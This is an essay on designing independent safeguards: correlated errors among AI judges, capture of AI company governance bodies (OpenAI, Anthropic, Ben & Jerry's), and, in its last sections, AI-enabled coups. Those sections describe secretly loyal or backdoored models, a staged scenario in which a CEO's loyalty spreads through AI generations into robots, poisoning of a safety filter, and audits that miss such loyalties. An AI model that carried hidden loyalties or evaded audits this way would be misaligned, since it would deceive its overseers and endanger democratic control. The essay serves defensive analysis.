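When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. Accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, and a list of suppliers would not have revealed the overlap.

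Some of this agreement may have innocent causes, such as an error in the answer key or an especially plausible wrong option. But a plausible wrong option can mislead a checker too. Suppose that model X gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and that model Y, which is just as accurate, checks X's answers and objects whenever its own answer differs. If Y's errors are independent of X's and it picks among three wrong options at random, it misses about 1.3 of X's 20 mistakes. If Y is wrong on half of the questions that X gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as X on 60% of those, it misses six.

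Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their errors as correct when it made the same errors. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong.

The same paper shows how shared errors can exclude people. In a simulation, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been independent.

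Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so high agreement alone proves little. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

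If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A similarity of zero would mean they match no more often than independent models. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

In one study, nine models judged 39 others on open-ended questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explained part of this, but controlling for it still left a clear link for every judge. One judge from the Qwen family gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, 51% to 41%.

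Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. This matters because people will probably rely on AI checkers most when the models are too capable for humans to check.

Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found only correlations. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one, so a model might spot an error it would have made itself. A company can't assume that the same figures apply to its own checker, but it can run its own test. It should give each candidate pair of models a few hundred problems with known answers, measure how often the checker accepts the other model's mistakes, and choose the pair with the least overlap among those accurate enough to use.

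When two models agree, their answers should count as somewhat more than one opinion but much less than two independent ones. Where possible, there should also be a different kind of check, such as running the code, repeating the measurement or asking a person who hasn't seen the models' answers.

### Looking for what the safeguards share

A designer can look for common causes by listing each node's employer, suppliers, training, data sources, funders and location. Under each heading, she groups nodes with the same entry into a *bloc*, counts the blocs, and checks whether any bloc is large enough to act or to block action.

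Under the officers' weighted vote, in which D and E have two votes each, a bloc with four of the seven votes can both release the weights and block a release. With some invented facts, the list might look like this:

| What they share | Blocs | Number of blocs | Votes in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} | 3 | 3 |
| Supplier of credentials | {A, B, C, D, E} | 1 | 7 |
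| Training | {A, D}, {B, C}, {E} | 3 | 3 |
| Source of evidence | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | 2 | 4 |
| Outside funder | {A, E}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 4 | 3 |
| Location | {A, B, C, D}, {E} | 2 | 5 |

The credential supplier is the worst problem because it could vote as all five officers. As with the officers' screens, fixing this takes at least three suppliers. D and E have different experts, but both experts use the same AI model to interpret the test results. An error in that model could mislead officers with four votes between them, much as one altered website misled every signer at Bybit. One of the experts should interpret the results without the model.

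The shared location is less serious because a fire that kept four officers from voting could paralyze the system but couldn't cause a wrongful release. The employer row is safe under this voting rule, although appointing several officers also lets a minister capture them in ways that a list like this won't show.

The list includes only the connections that somebody thinks of, so it would have missed the students' cosines. The designer should also test the officers as Knight and Leveson tested their programs, by slipping flawed proposals into practice sessions. If D and E each miss 10% of 200 planted flaws, and their errors are independent, about two flaws should get past both of them. If 12 do, she should treat D and E as partly one bloc, even if she can't say why.

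No such test can prove independence for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about software on which lives depend. Regulators usually interpret the safety standard for critical aircraft systems as at most one failure in a billion hours, which a single system would take more than 100,000 years to run. The officers' 0.00003% can't be checked either. If even a hundredth of each officer's chance of capture came from a cause they all shared, the true risk under unanimity would be about 0.05%, or 1,600 times that figure.

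## Capture through appointments, money and rule changes

The same minister may have chosen A, B and C. Under the weighted vote, his appointees have three of the seven votes, one short of the number needed for a release. He has no vote, but he may have powers that matter more. If he can fill E's seat when her term ends, his appointees will have five votes. If he sets D's salary, D may hesitate to vote against him. If he can dismiss officers, he can remove those he can't persuade. And if he can amend the rule so that three votes are enough, A, B and C can release the weights immediately without breaking any rule.

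The powers to appoint, pay and dismiss officers and to amend the rules affect every later vote, while a single vote settles only one question. A minister can influence votes without using these powers, because an officer who expects to lose her job may change her vote beforehand, leaving no order or bribe for an investigator to find.

Using these powers openly is riskier. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. But the public was so angry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon himself resigned the following August.

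Changing the rules can be a quieter and longer-lasting way to capture an institution. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution. They changed the rules so that they could nominate Constitutional Court judges without the opposition's agreement, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. The court could still strike down most kinds of law, but by 2013 the governing parties had chosen most of its judges.

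### Madison's argument in Federalist 51

James Madison wrote *Federalist 51* in 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution. He wanted to explain how the branches of government could stay separate when each would be tempted to absorb the others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Liberty requires different people to exercise the different powers of government, so each branch needs a will of its own.
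2. The members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another.
3. They should also depend on each other as little as possible for their pay. If the legislature could cut a judge's salary, the judge's independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".
4. Officials are not angels, so written boundaries won't restrain them. Each branch needs both the legal means to resist the others and members with a personal motive to use them. Officials who enjoy the powers of their office will defend it, and so "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".
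5. Equal means are not enough, because an elected legislature is naturally the strongest branch. It should therefore have two houses with different methods of election, and the president should have more strength to resist it. Under the proposed constitution, voters chose the House of Representatives and state legislatures chose the Senate.
6. Dividing power again between the federal government and the states adds a second protection, and a large country has so many interests that a majority can't easily unite to oppress the rest.

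Alexander Hamilton put the third step more bluntly in *Federalist 79*: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

The fourth step is the weakest because Madison assumed that officials would be loyal to their branch, but many are more loyal to their party. Levinson and Pildes (2006) argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* that the rivalry between Congress and the president largely disappears when one party controls both. An ambitious senator from the president's party then has a reason to help the president.

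Madison thought each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, but he made an exception for judges. They need special qualifications, and he expected permanent tenure to "soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever had appointed them. Similarly, a minister has much less influence over officers appointed for one ten-year term than over officers whose contracts come up for renewal every year.

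### When splitting a regulator makes bribery harder

Madison relied on officials who would oppose each other. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that dividing regulators can help even when all of them would take a bribe, because a regulator who sees only part of a firm's information has less discretion and so can offer the firm less in return.

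Suppose a firm has two damaging secrets. It gains $10 million if both stay hidden, $2 million if only one does, and nothing if both come out. An inspector who has found both secrets can ask up to $10 million for her silence, so the government has to offer her at least that much to report them.

Now suppose two inspectors have each found one secret. If each expects the other to report, each one's silence is worth only $2 million to the firm, so the government can keep both honest for about $4 million in total. If only one has found anything, his silence is worth $8 million, so each inspector's reward should depend on what the other reports.

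The saving disappears if the firm can bribe both inspectors in one deal. Their joint silence is worth $10 million to the firm, so their rewards must again add up to $10 million. The saving also disappears if hiding each secret is worth $5 million whether or not the other comes out. If hiding just one secret is worth $8 million, splitting the job makes matters worse, because each inspector can ask for $8 million even when the other is honest.

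Two separate inspectors are most useful when a bad report from either is enough to stop a release, because a firm then gains nothing by bribing only one of them. If a good report from either is enough to approve the release, the firm needs to bribe only the cheaper one.

### Guardians who can be removed, and guardians who can't

Someone also has to be able to appoint and dismiss the inspectors. If nobody can dismiss them, they may become careless, fanatical or corrupt and stay in office, but if someone can, they may not stand up to that person. Deciding who controls the people who hold vetoes is harder than deciding how many vetoes there should be.

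*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines AI companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors but let "self-appointed mission guardians" override those investors. The usual criticism is that such guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all want profits. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody and gain nothing from doing the job well, so they may harm both the investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

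Their first case is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their conflicts in private.

In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. They wanted to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever lost its chief executive, who resigned, and billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was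 worth. In 2022 the dispute led Unilever to give the licensee everything it needed to continue those sales permanently.

Ben & Jerry's directors had strong authority over the brand's mission, but Unilever could use its commercial powers to get around them. It spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025. That December, according to press reports, the new owner introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, had been hard to dismiss, but the limit made her ineligible to serve.

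### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI is Fried and Reiter's other example of guardians whom investors couldn't remove. In 2023 a non-profit's board controlled the company that investors had funded. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they depended on him for much of what they knew about the company. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to remove him, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023, two executives told the directors about their own problems with him. Toner said the directors kept their plans from almost everyone because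 they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

Their secrecy in removing Altman left OpenAI's directors unprepared for the reaction. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

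A law firm later reviewed the episode for a new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but without a full inquiry, and had not expected its decision to destabilise the company. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Fried and Reiter say that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the precise motives remain disputed.

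The employees had no formal power to block Altman's dismissal, but they could block it in practice because the company was worth little without them. A designer who counted only the directors' votes would have missed the largest group able to block the decision. The employees also had money at stake, so they were not neutral judges of whether the board was right, though many may have trusted Altman more than directors who wouldn't explain their decision.

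### OpenAI since the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. It can also veto major transactions.

A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit power to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Fried and Reiter, the company's directors must also disregard investors' financial interests on safety and security matters.

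The committee has strong formal powers, but in May 2026 every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Kolter and Christiano can judge a release without having helped to plan it, but they aren't a majority of the Foundation's board.

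The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate to halt a release. If a halt cut the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have given to charity. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have limited the non-profit mainly to handing out grants.

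Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group's members therefore advise the head of the company that employs them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee has to step in if it disagrees with the decision.

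In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Public reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, and it isn't publicly known whether Altman decided alone, followed the advisory group or gave way to the committee. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch date for safety, but very little evidence about whether the committee could stop a release that Altman wanted.

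The agreement behind the committee's power can change too. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that if it made a stock-market listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general would have to agree. They are better placed to hold this power than anyone inside the company because they don't own shares in OpenAI, but they are politicians, and a large employer can put pressure on them.

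### Anthropic's trust and its founders

After OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, with voting rights divided among five classes:

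- **Class T** is one share that belongs to the trust. It elects and removes four of the seven directors.
- **Class F** is one share that belongs to Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.
- **Class A** is what the public can buy. All its holders together have the remaining 49.9%.
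- **Class E** gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on certain limited matters.
- **Class N**, mainly for business partners such as Google and Amazon, has no ordinary vote.

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first draft of the prospectus had no founders' share and a later draft added it. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, so any four of them can control general shareholder votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as everyone else's.

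A founder can lose their seat in Founder LLC by quitting, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The special share lapses about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

The trust can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through the directors it elects (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It elects four of the seven directors. If the three directors whom shareholders elect support Amodei, any one of the trust's four can block his dismissal.

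One empty seat is enough to remove that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, before the listing. The board could then split three to three, and the charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in a vote on releasing a model. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

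The trustees choose their own successors, though the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Madison would probably have worried about their motives. Trustees without a financial stake have less reason to compromise their duties for money, but they also have little to lose by avoiding a fight with the founders.

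### Can investors still end the trust?

In May 2026 Fried and Reiter reported that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust and remove its directors. They called this a "kill switch", and it was their main reason for thinking that Anthropic was less likely than OpenAI to have a disastrous conflict. The full details of the kill switch were not public.

The charter in force in early October contained no such clause. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any kill switch must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

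The listing then changed who holds the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker, writing on the day of the listing, says only that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

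None of these accounts shows that outside investors can still end the trust on their own, and the new voting shares make it doubtful. If ending the trust takes a supermajority of general votes, public shareholders, who together hold at most 49.9%, can't do it without the founders. The founders would also need other shareholders' votes, since 50.1% is not a supermajority.

If thezvi is right, the people who can disable the safeguard are now mainly the people it is supposed to guard against. That may be an improvement if the danger is investors who want faster profits, but it is worse if the danger is founders who lose their caution or want power for themselves. The employees are the remaining check, and their vote gives them a lawful version of the power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, though OpenAI's staff used that power to bring the chief executive back.

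### Who can act and who can block

The table combines these rules with ordinary Delaware company law, under which the board appoints the chief executive and charter changes normally need approval from both the board and the stockholders.

| Action | OpenAI: who can do it | OpenAI: who can block it | Anthropic: who can do it | Anthropic: who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Altman or his designate | Safety and Security Committee; company board | Management, though the prospectus doesn't clearly assign the decision | Board majority |
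| Halt a release | Altman; Safety and Security Committee; company board | Nobody directly, but the Foundation can replace directors | Management; board majority | Any one of the trust's directors, if management and the other three directors want the release |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Majority of the company board | The Foundation, by replacing directors; in practice, staff and investors | Majority of the board | Any one of the trust's directors, if the other three directors back him |
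| Change the rules | Board and stockholders; OpenAI and the attorneys general for the 2025 agreement | The Foundation, through the directors it appoints; the attorneys general for the 2025 agreement | Board and stockholders; possibly founders with employees for the trust's powers | Founders, with 50.1% of general votes; the trust's directors, for changes that need the board |

The most surprising gap is in Anthropic's first row. Frazier said he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company has since rewritten the policy. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust apparently elected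 both as directors. Giving that committee a written power to halt a release would be a simple improvement.

Nominations are another weak point. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee, and its committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister (KSL). She also chairs the board. Neither role gives her the trust's votes, but someone who helps choose the candidates can influence who joins the board without voting on the final choice.

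### How much do two failures prove?

Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will again choose guardians whom investors can't remove. They know of only two firms that have had such guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both went through a public crisis. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but doesn't say which.

Fried and Reiter rely on only two cases, as they acknowledge, and neither is clear-cut. Unilever's £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer-health business also failed in January 2022 and upset its shareholders, so it is hard to know how much the ice cream business contributed to the lost value or the chief executive's departure. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything but didn't. If the law firm's review was right that the dismissal wasn't about product safety, the episode is also weaker evidence about guardians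 who sacrifice profit for safety than Fried and Reiter suggest.

Successful guardians are also harder to notice than failed ones. For two decades Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disputes privately, and some of those settlements may have protected the company's mission. A chief executive who drops a reckless plan because he expects the guardians to stop it leaves no public record.

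A kill switch protects investors, but Fried and Reiter accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. If guardians let a company release a model that helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will own no shares in the company. Fried and Reiter say in a footnote that they don't know whether guardians like OpenAI's are good for society. They also doubt that guardians at one or two firms achieve much, since competitors without guardians can take the opportunities that cautious firms give up. This objection is serious, but it supports giving guardians to every leading firm at least as much as it supports giving them to none.

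Fried and Reiter argue persuasively that guardians can defeat their own purpose. But OpenAI's directors failed largely because they lacked good information, a prepared explanation and the support of the staff, and an investor kill switch would have supplied none of these. It would also have given the final say to people with a direct interest in the outcome. A better compromise is to let someone who gains nothing from a release, such as a court, remove a guardian for listed causes like corruption or neglect. Guardians could serve one long, non-renewable term. Under these rules, an honest guardian with bad judgement would stay in place for years, so the guardian's powers should be narrow, such as delaying a release but not running the company.

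### Four layers in the White House accord

The same test applies to a government plan with several layers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

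Internal controls are run by employees, whom the company hires, pays and can dismiss. These employees know the most about the models, so internal controls can catch honest mistakes early, but they are weak against a chief executive who has already made a decision.

An external auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses the firm and pays its fee. If the audited company does both, it may drop an auditor that writes harsh reports. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after years of false accounts.

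Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the effect of the payment change alone is unknown. AI companies could pay into a similar pool, though far fewer people are qualified to audit advanced models than factory pollution.

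**The board committee** is only as independent as the people who elect the directors. The Foundation elects them at OpenAI, and the trust elects a majority of them at Anthropic. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to check him.

**The government overseer** is the only layer that the companies neither appoint nor pay. On October 4, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", which may include this job. If the president can fire the overseer at will, the overseer can resist a company more easily than he can resist the president. He would offer little protection if a president wanted a company to release something dangerous or build it for him.

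The four layers provide fewer than four independent checks when grouped, as the officers were, by who can appoint and dismiss. Meta has two, because Zuckerberg ultimately controls the first three layers and the president controls the fourth. OpenAI and Anthropic arguably have three, since the Foundation and the trust are partly separate from management. A shared pool for auditors would add another check at every company. A law that gave the overseer a fixed term and required a stated cause for dismissal would also add one, if the courts allowed Congress to limit the president in this way. Until a law makes the accord binding, each company can also escape all four layers by withdrawing from it.

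## Preventing a small group from seizing power with AI

An overseer whom the president can dismiss is little help against a president who wants AI systems to obey him personally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers this danger among others and sets out most of what a threat model should contain. The asset to protect is lawful control of a state, and the failure is a takeover by a small group or even one person. The adversaries are mainly heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, who all start with legitimate access. The threat depends on AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. Autocracies face the threat too, but the proposed safeguards are for democracies.

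Three things could make such a coup much easier. The first is a *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly obey one leader. For example, a government might train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first. Such loyalty might also arise without anyone planning it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading AI models gave investment advice to a fictional company, and concludes that the models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. Giving skewed investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, but the result suggests that putting a model under one boss can affect its judgement.

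A *secret loyalty* is one that users and auditors don't know about. Forethought worries most about company leaders, who could spread one like this:

1. A chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next.
4. The army buys robots that these systems designed, and the robots pass its tests.
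5. The robots seize power when he gives the order.

The third danger is *exclusive access*. A company may have good reasons to keep its best hacking or weapons-design model from the public, while its chief executive demands a version without restrictions. Such exclusive access would also make secret loyalties easier to plant, because nobody else would have tools good enough to find them.

### Do rulers still need other people?

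The central premise is that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. Together, these people can block a seizure of power, although no constitution gives them a formal veto. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

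Human refusal is a real but unreliable check on power, because people often cooperate. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army sent them in without him. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

The best evidence that AI reduces a ruler's need for other people's cooperation comes from surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI dramatically reduces the labour such surveillance requires. Surveillance is an easy case, though, because most of the work is processing information. A ruler who wants to occupy a parliament will need soldiers until robots can replace them, and those robots will need power stations and factories that people may still run.

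A plotter could make a coup easier by replacing only some of the people it needs with AI systems. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each with an independent 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all ten go along is about 11%. If obedient AI systems replace seven of them, the chance that the remaining three all go along is about 51%. Real commanders watch each other, so their choices aren't independent, and one open refusal might stop the rest. It is still only a forecast that a ruler could do without people altogether, but partial automation could weaken the check that human refusal provides long before then.

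### Who commands the robots and who builds them

Forethought proposes dividing authority over military AI so that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. An army could keep its normal chain of command, so that a general can move a large force only through junior officers who each control a few machines. Alternatively, a large force could act as one group but obey only orders that several people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

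If a coup would take 300 of an army's 1,000 armed robots and no officer commands more than 50, a plotter needs at least six officers. That isn't much protection against a president who can promote six loyalists. A more speculative rule would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used to put down an uprising. If the robots obeyed the rule, soldiers could still thwart a coup by refusing to attack civilians, as they did in Moscow in 1991.

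Forethought also wants the army to use several suppliers, in case one of them has planted a secret loyalty in its robots. Three equal suppliers would be too few in this example, because each would have built about 333 robots and a coup takes only 300. Four would be enough, unless they all used the same company's AI to design their robots. A remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the robots' AI would be a last resort. But whoever controls the switch could also disarm the country, so using it should require several people's approval.

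Inside AI companies, different human teams should control different stages of development, even once AI can do all the work. For example, one team might prepare the training data while another runs the training. Several people should review the code, and the security measures should hold even against the most senior executives. The company should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that somebody planted during training.

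Someone also has to interpret the rules, for example to decide whom a military robot should obey if the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. Training robots to defer completely to a committee could allow the committee to stage a coup itself. Forethought suggests that AI might instead predict what the committee would say in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined. Its firmest advice is to test the rules on as many unusual cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

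### Finding a secret loyalty

Dividing authority helps only if people can find out what AI systems are doing. Forethought wants companies to publish their *model specs*, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and to log how people use AI, especially when they use it to build new AI. Outside experts and legislators from all major parties should receive sensitive information that the public can't see. Auditors should be able to inspect the training data, the code and the model's internal workings.

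*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows why auditors need such deep access. When a user already held extreme views, each of the paper's three small, secretly loyal models encouraged violence and other extreme acts that would help one politician. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and in at most one in 40 where the user lacked those views. Auditors without deep access never exposed the loyalty when they knew what kind of user triggered it but not whom it served. Those who knew the politician's name but not the trigger did a little better, but at best they exposed the loyalty in 17% of 30 attempts on one model.

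An AI's secret loyalty must benefit somebody, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a place to start. An auditor can first test for loyalty to the people named in the threat model, including the chief executive. But testing for loyalty to 50 people under 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

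Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random transcripts from each data set. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the model gave its highest warning to seven transcripts, five of which were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, it gave that warning to three, one of which was poisoned. The first sample would contain about 12 poisoned transcripts on average, so the model probably missed more than half at that warning level. Finding one poisoned transcript is enough to start an investigation, but these samples are too small to show how reliable the method is.

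A more skilled attacker could also use training data that looks innocent. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research on this and an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. It therefore recommends that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the models they test, and that companies restrict access to the training process, even for executives.

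Nobody has yet shown that it is practical to give a model a much broader loyalty, which would lead it to look for any chance to help its master. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes such broad loyalties as the most concerning. Even the narrow loyalty worked less reliably in conversations unlike those Lamerton and Roger had used for training, so a plotter's robots might fail to act during a coup.

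Auditors also need an incentive to find problems. An article in Policy Gradients argues that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that secretly favours an AI company but much less incentive to catch one that favours the president, so the legislature should have its own auditors.

### Why one holder can be worse than two

Forethought argues that a dangerous AI capability poses the greatest risk when only one actor has access to it. If many actors have access, they can keep each other in check. Denying everyone access prevents misuse only as long as the model's safeguards hold, because the first person to get around them would become the only one with the capability.

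Suppose each holder of an AI capability has a 5% chance of trying to seize power with it, and a sole holder who tries succeeds half the time. The risk of a successful coup is then 2.5%. Adding a second, independent holder raises the chance that at least one tries to almost 10%. But if each can stop the other nine times out of ten, the risk of a successful coup falls to about 1%. If the capability instead gives the advantage to whoever strikes first, so that attempts still succeed half the time, the second holder raises the risk to 4.9%. Sharing therefore makes most sense for capabilities that help people resist a coup as much as they help someone stage one.

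Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for four kinds of capability:

| Capability | Who should have access | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Few users, with oversight by several government bodies | Wide access could arm terrorists and hostile states |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, then others | The same skills can repair a weakness or exploit it |
| AI research | Employees on several teams and outside auditors | Otherwise one group could plant loyalties that nobody else can detect |
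| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many trusted groups, including all political parties | It is mostly useful, and dangerous mainly when only one side has it |

Sharing a capability with more holders is risky because each of them might leak it. Forethought responds that outsiders who can't have the capability itself should at least see logs of how others use it. Sharing logs is less risky, but an overseer who reads about a superhuman hacking operation afterwards may not understand it or be able to stop it. Forethought also cites the need for rival holders as one of its main arguments against a single national AI project.

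### Safeguards that a leader can remove

Someone planning a coup will try to remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this, but argues that the other party to a contract would have to agree to some changes, and that powerful people who benefit from transparency would resist losing it. It also makes the persuasive point that many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined plotter could remove would prevent some coups.

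Forethought also replies that leaders should support protections because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This reply is weaker, because a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company has a fairly good idea of who will be.

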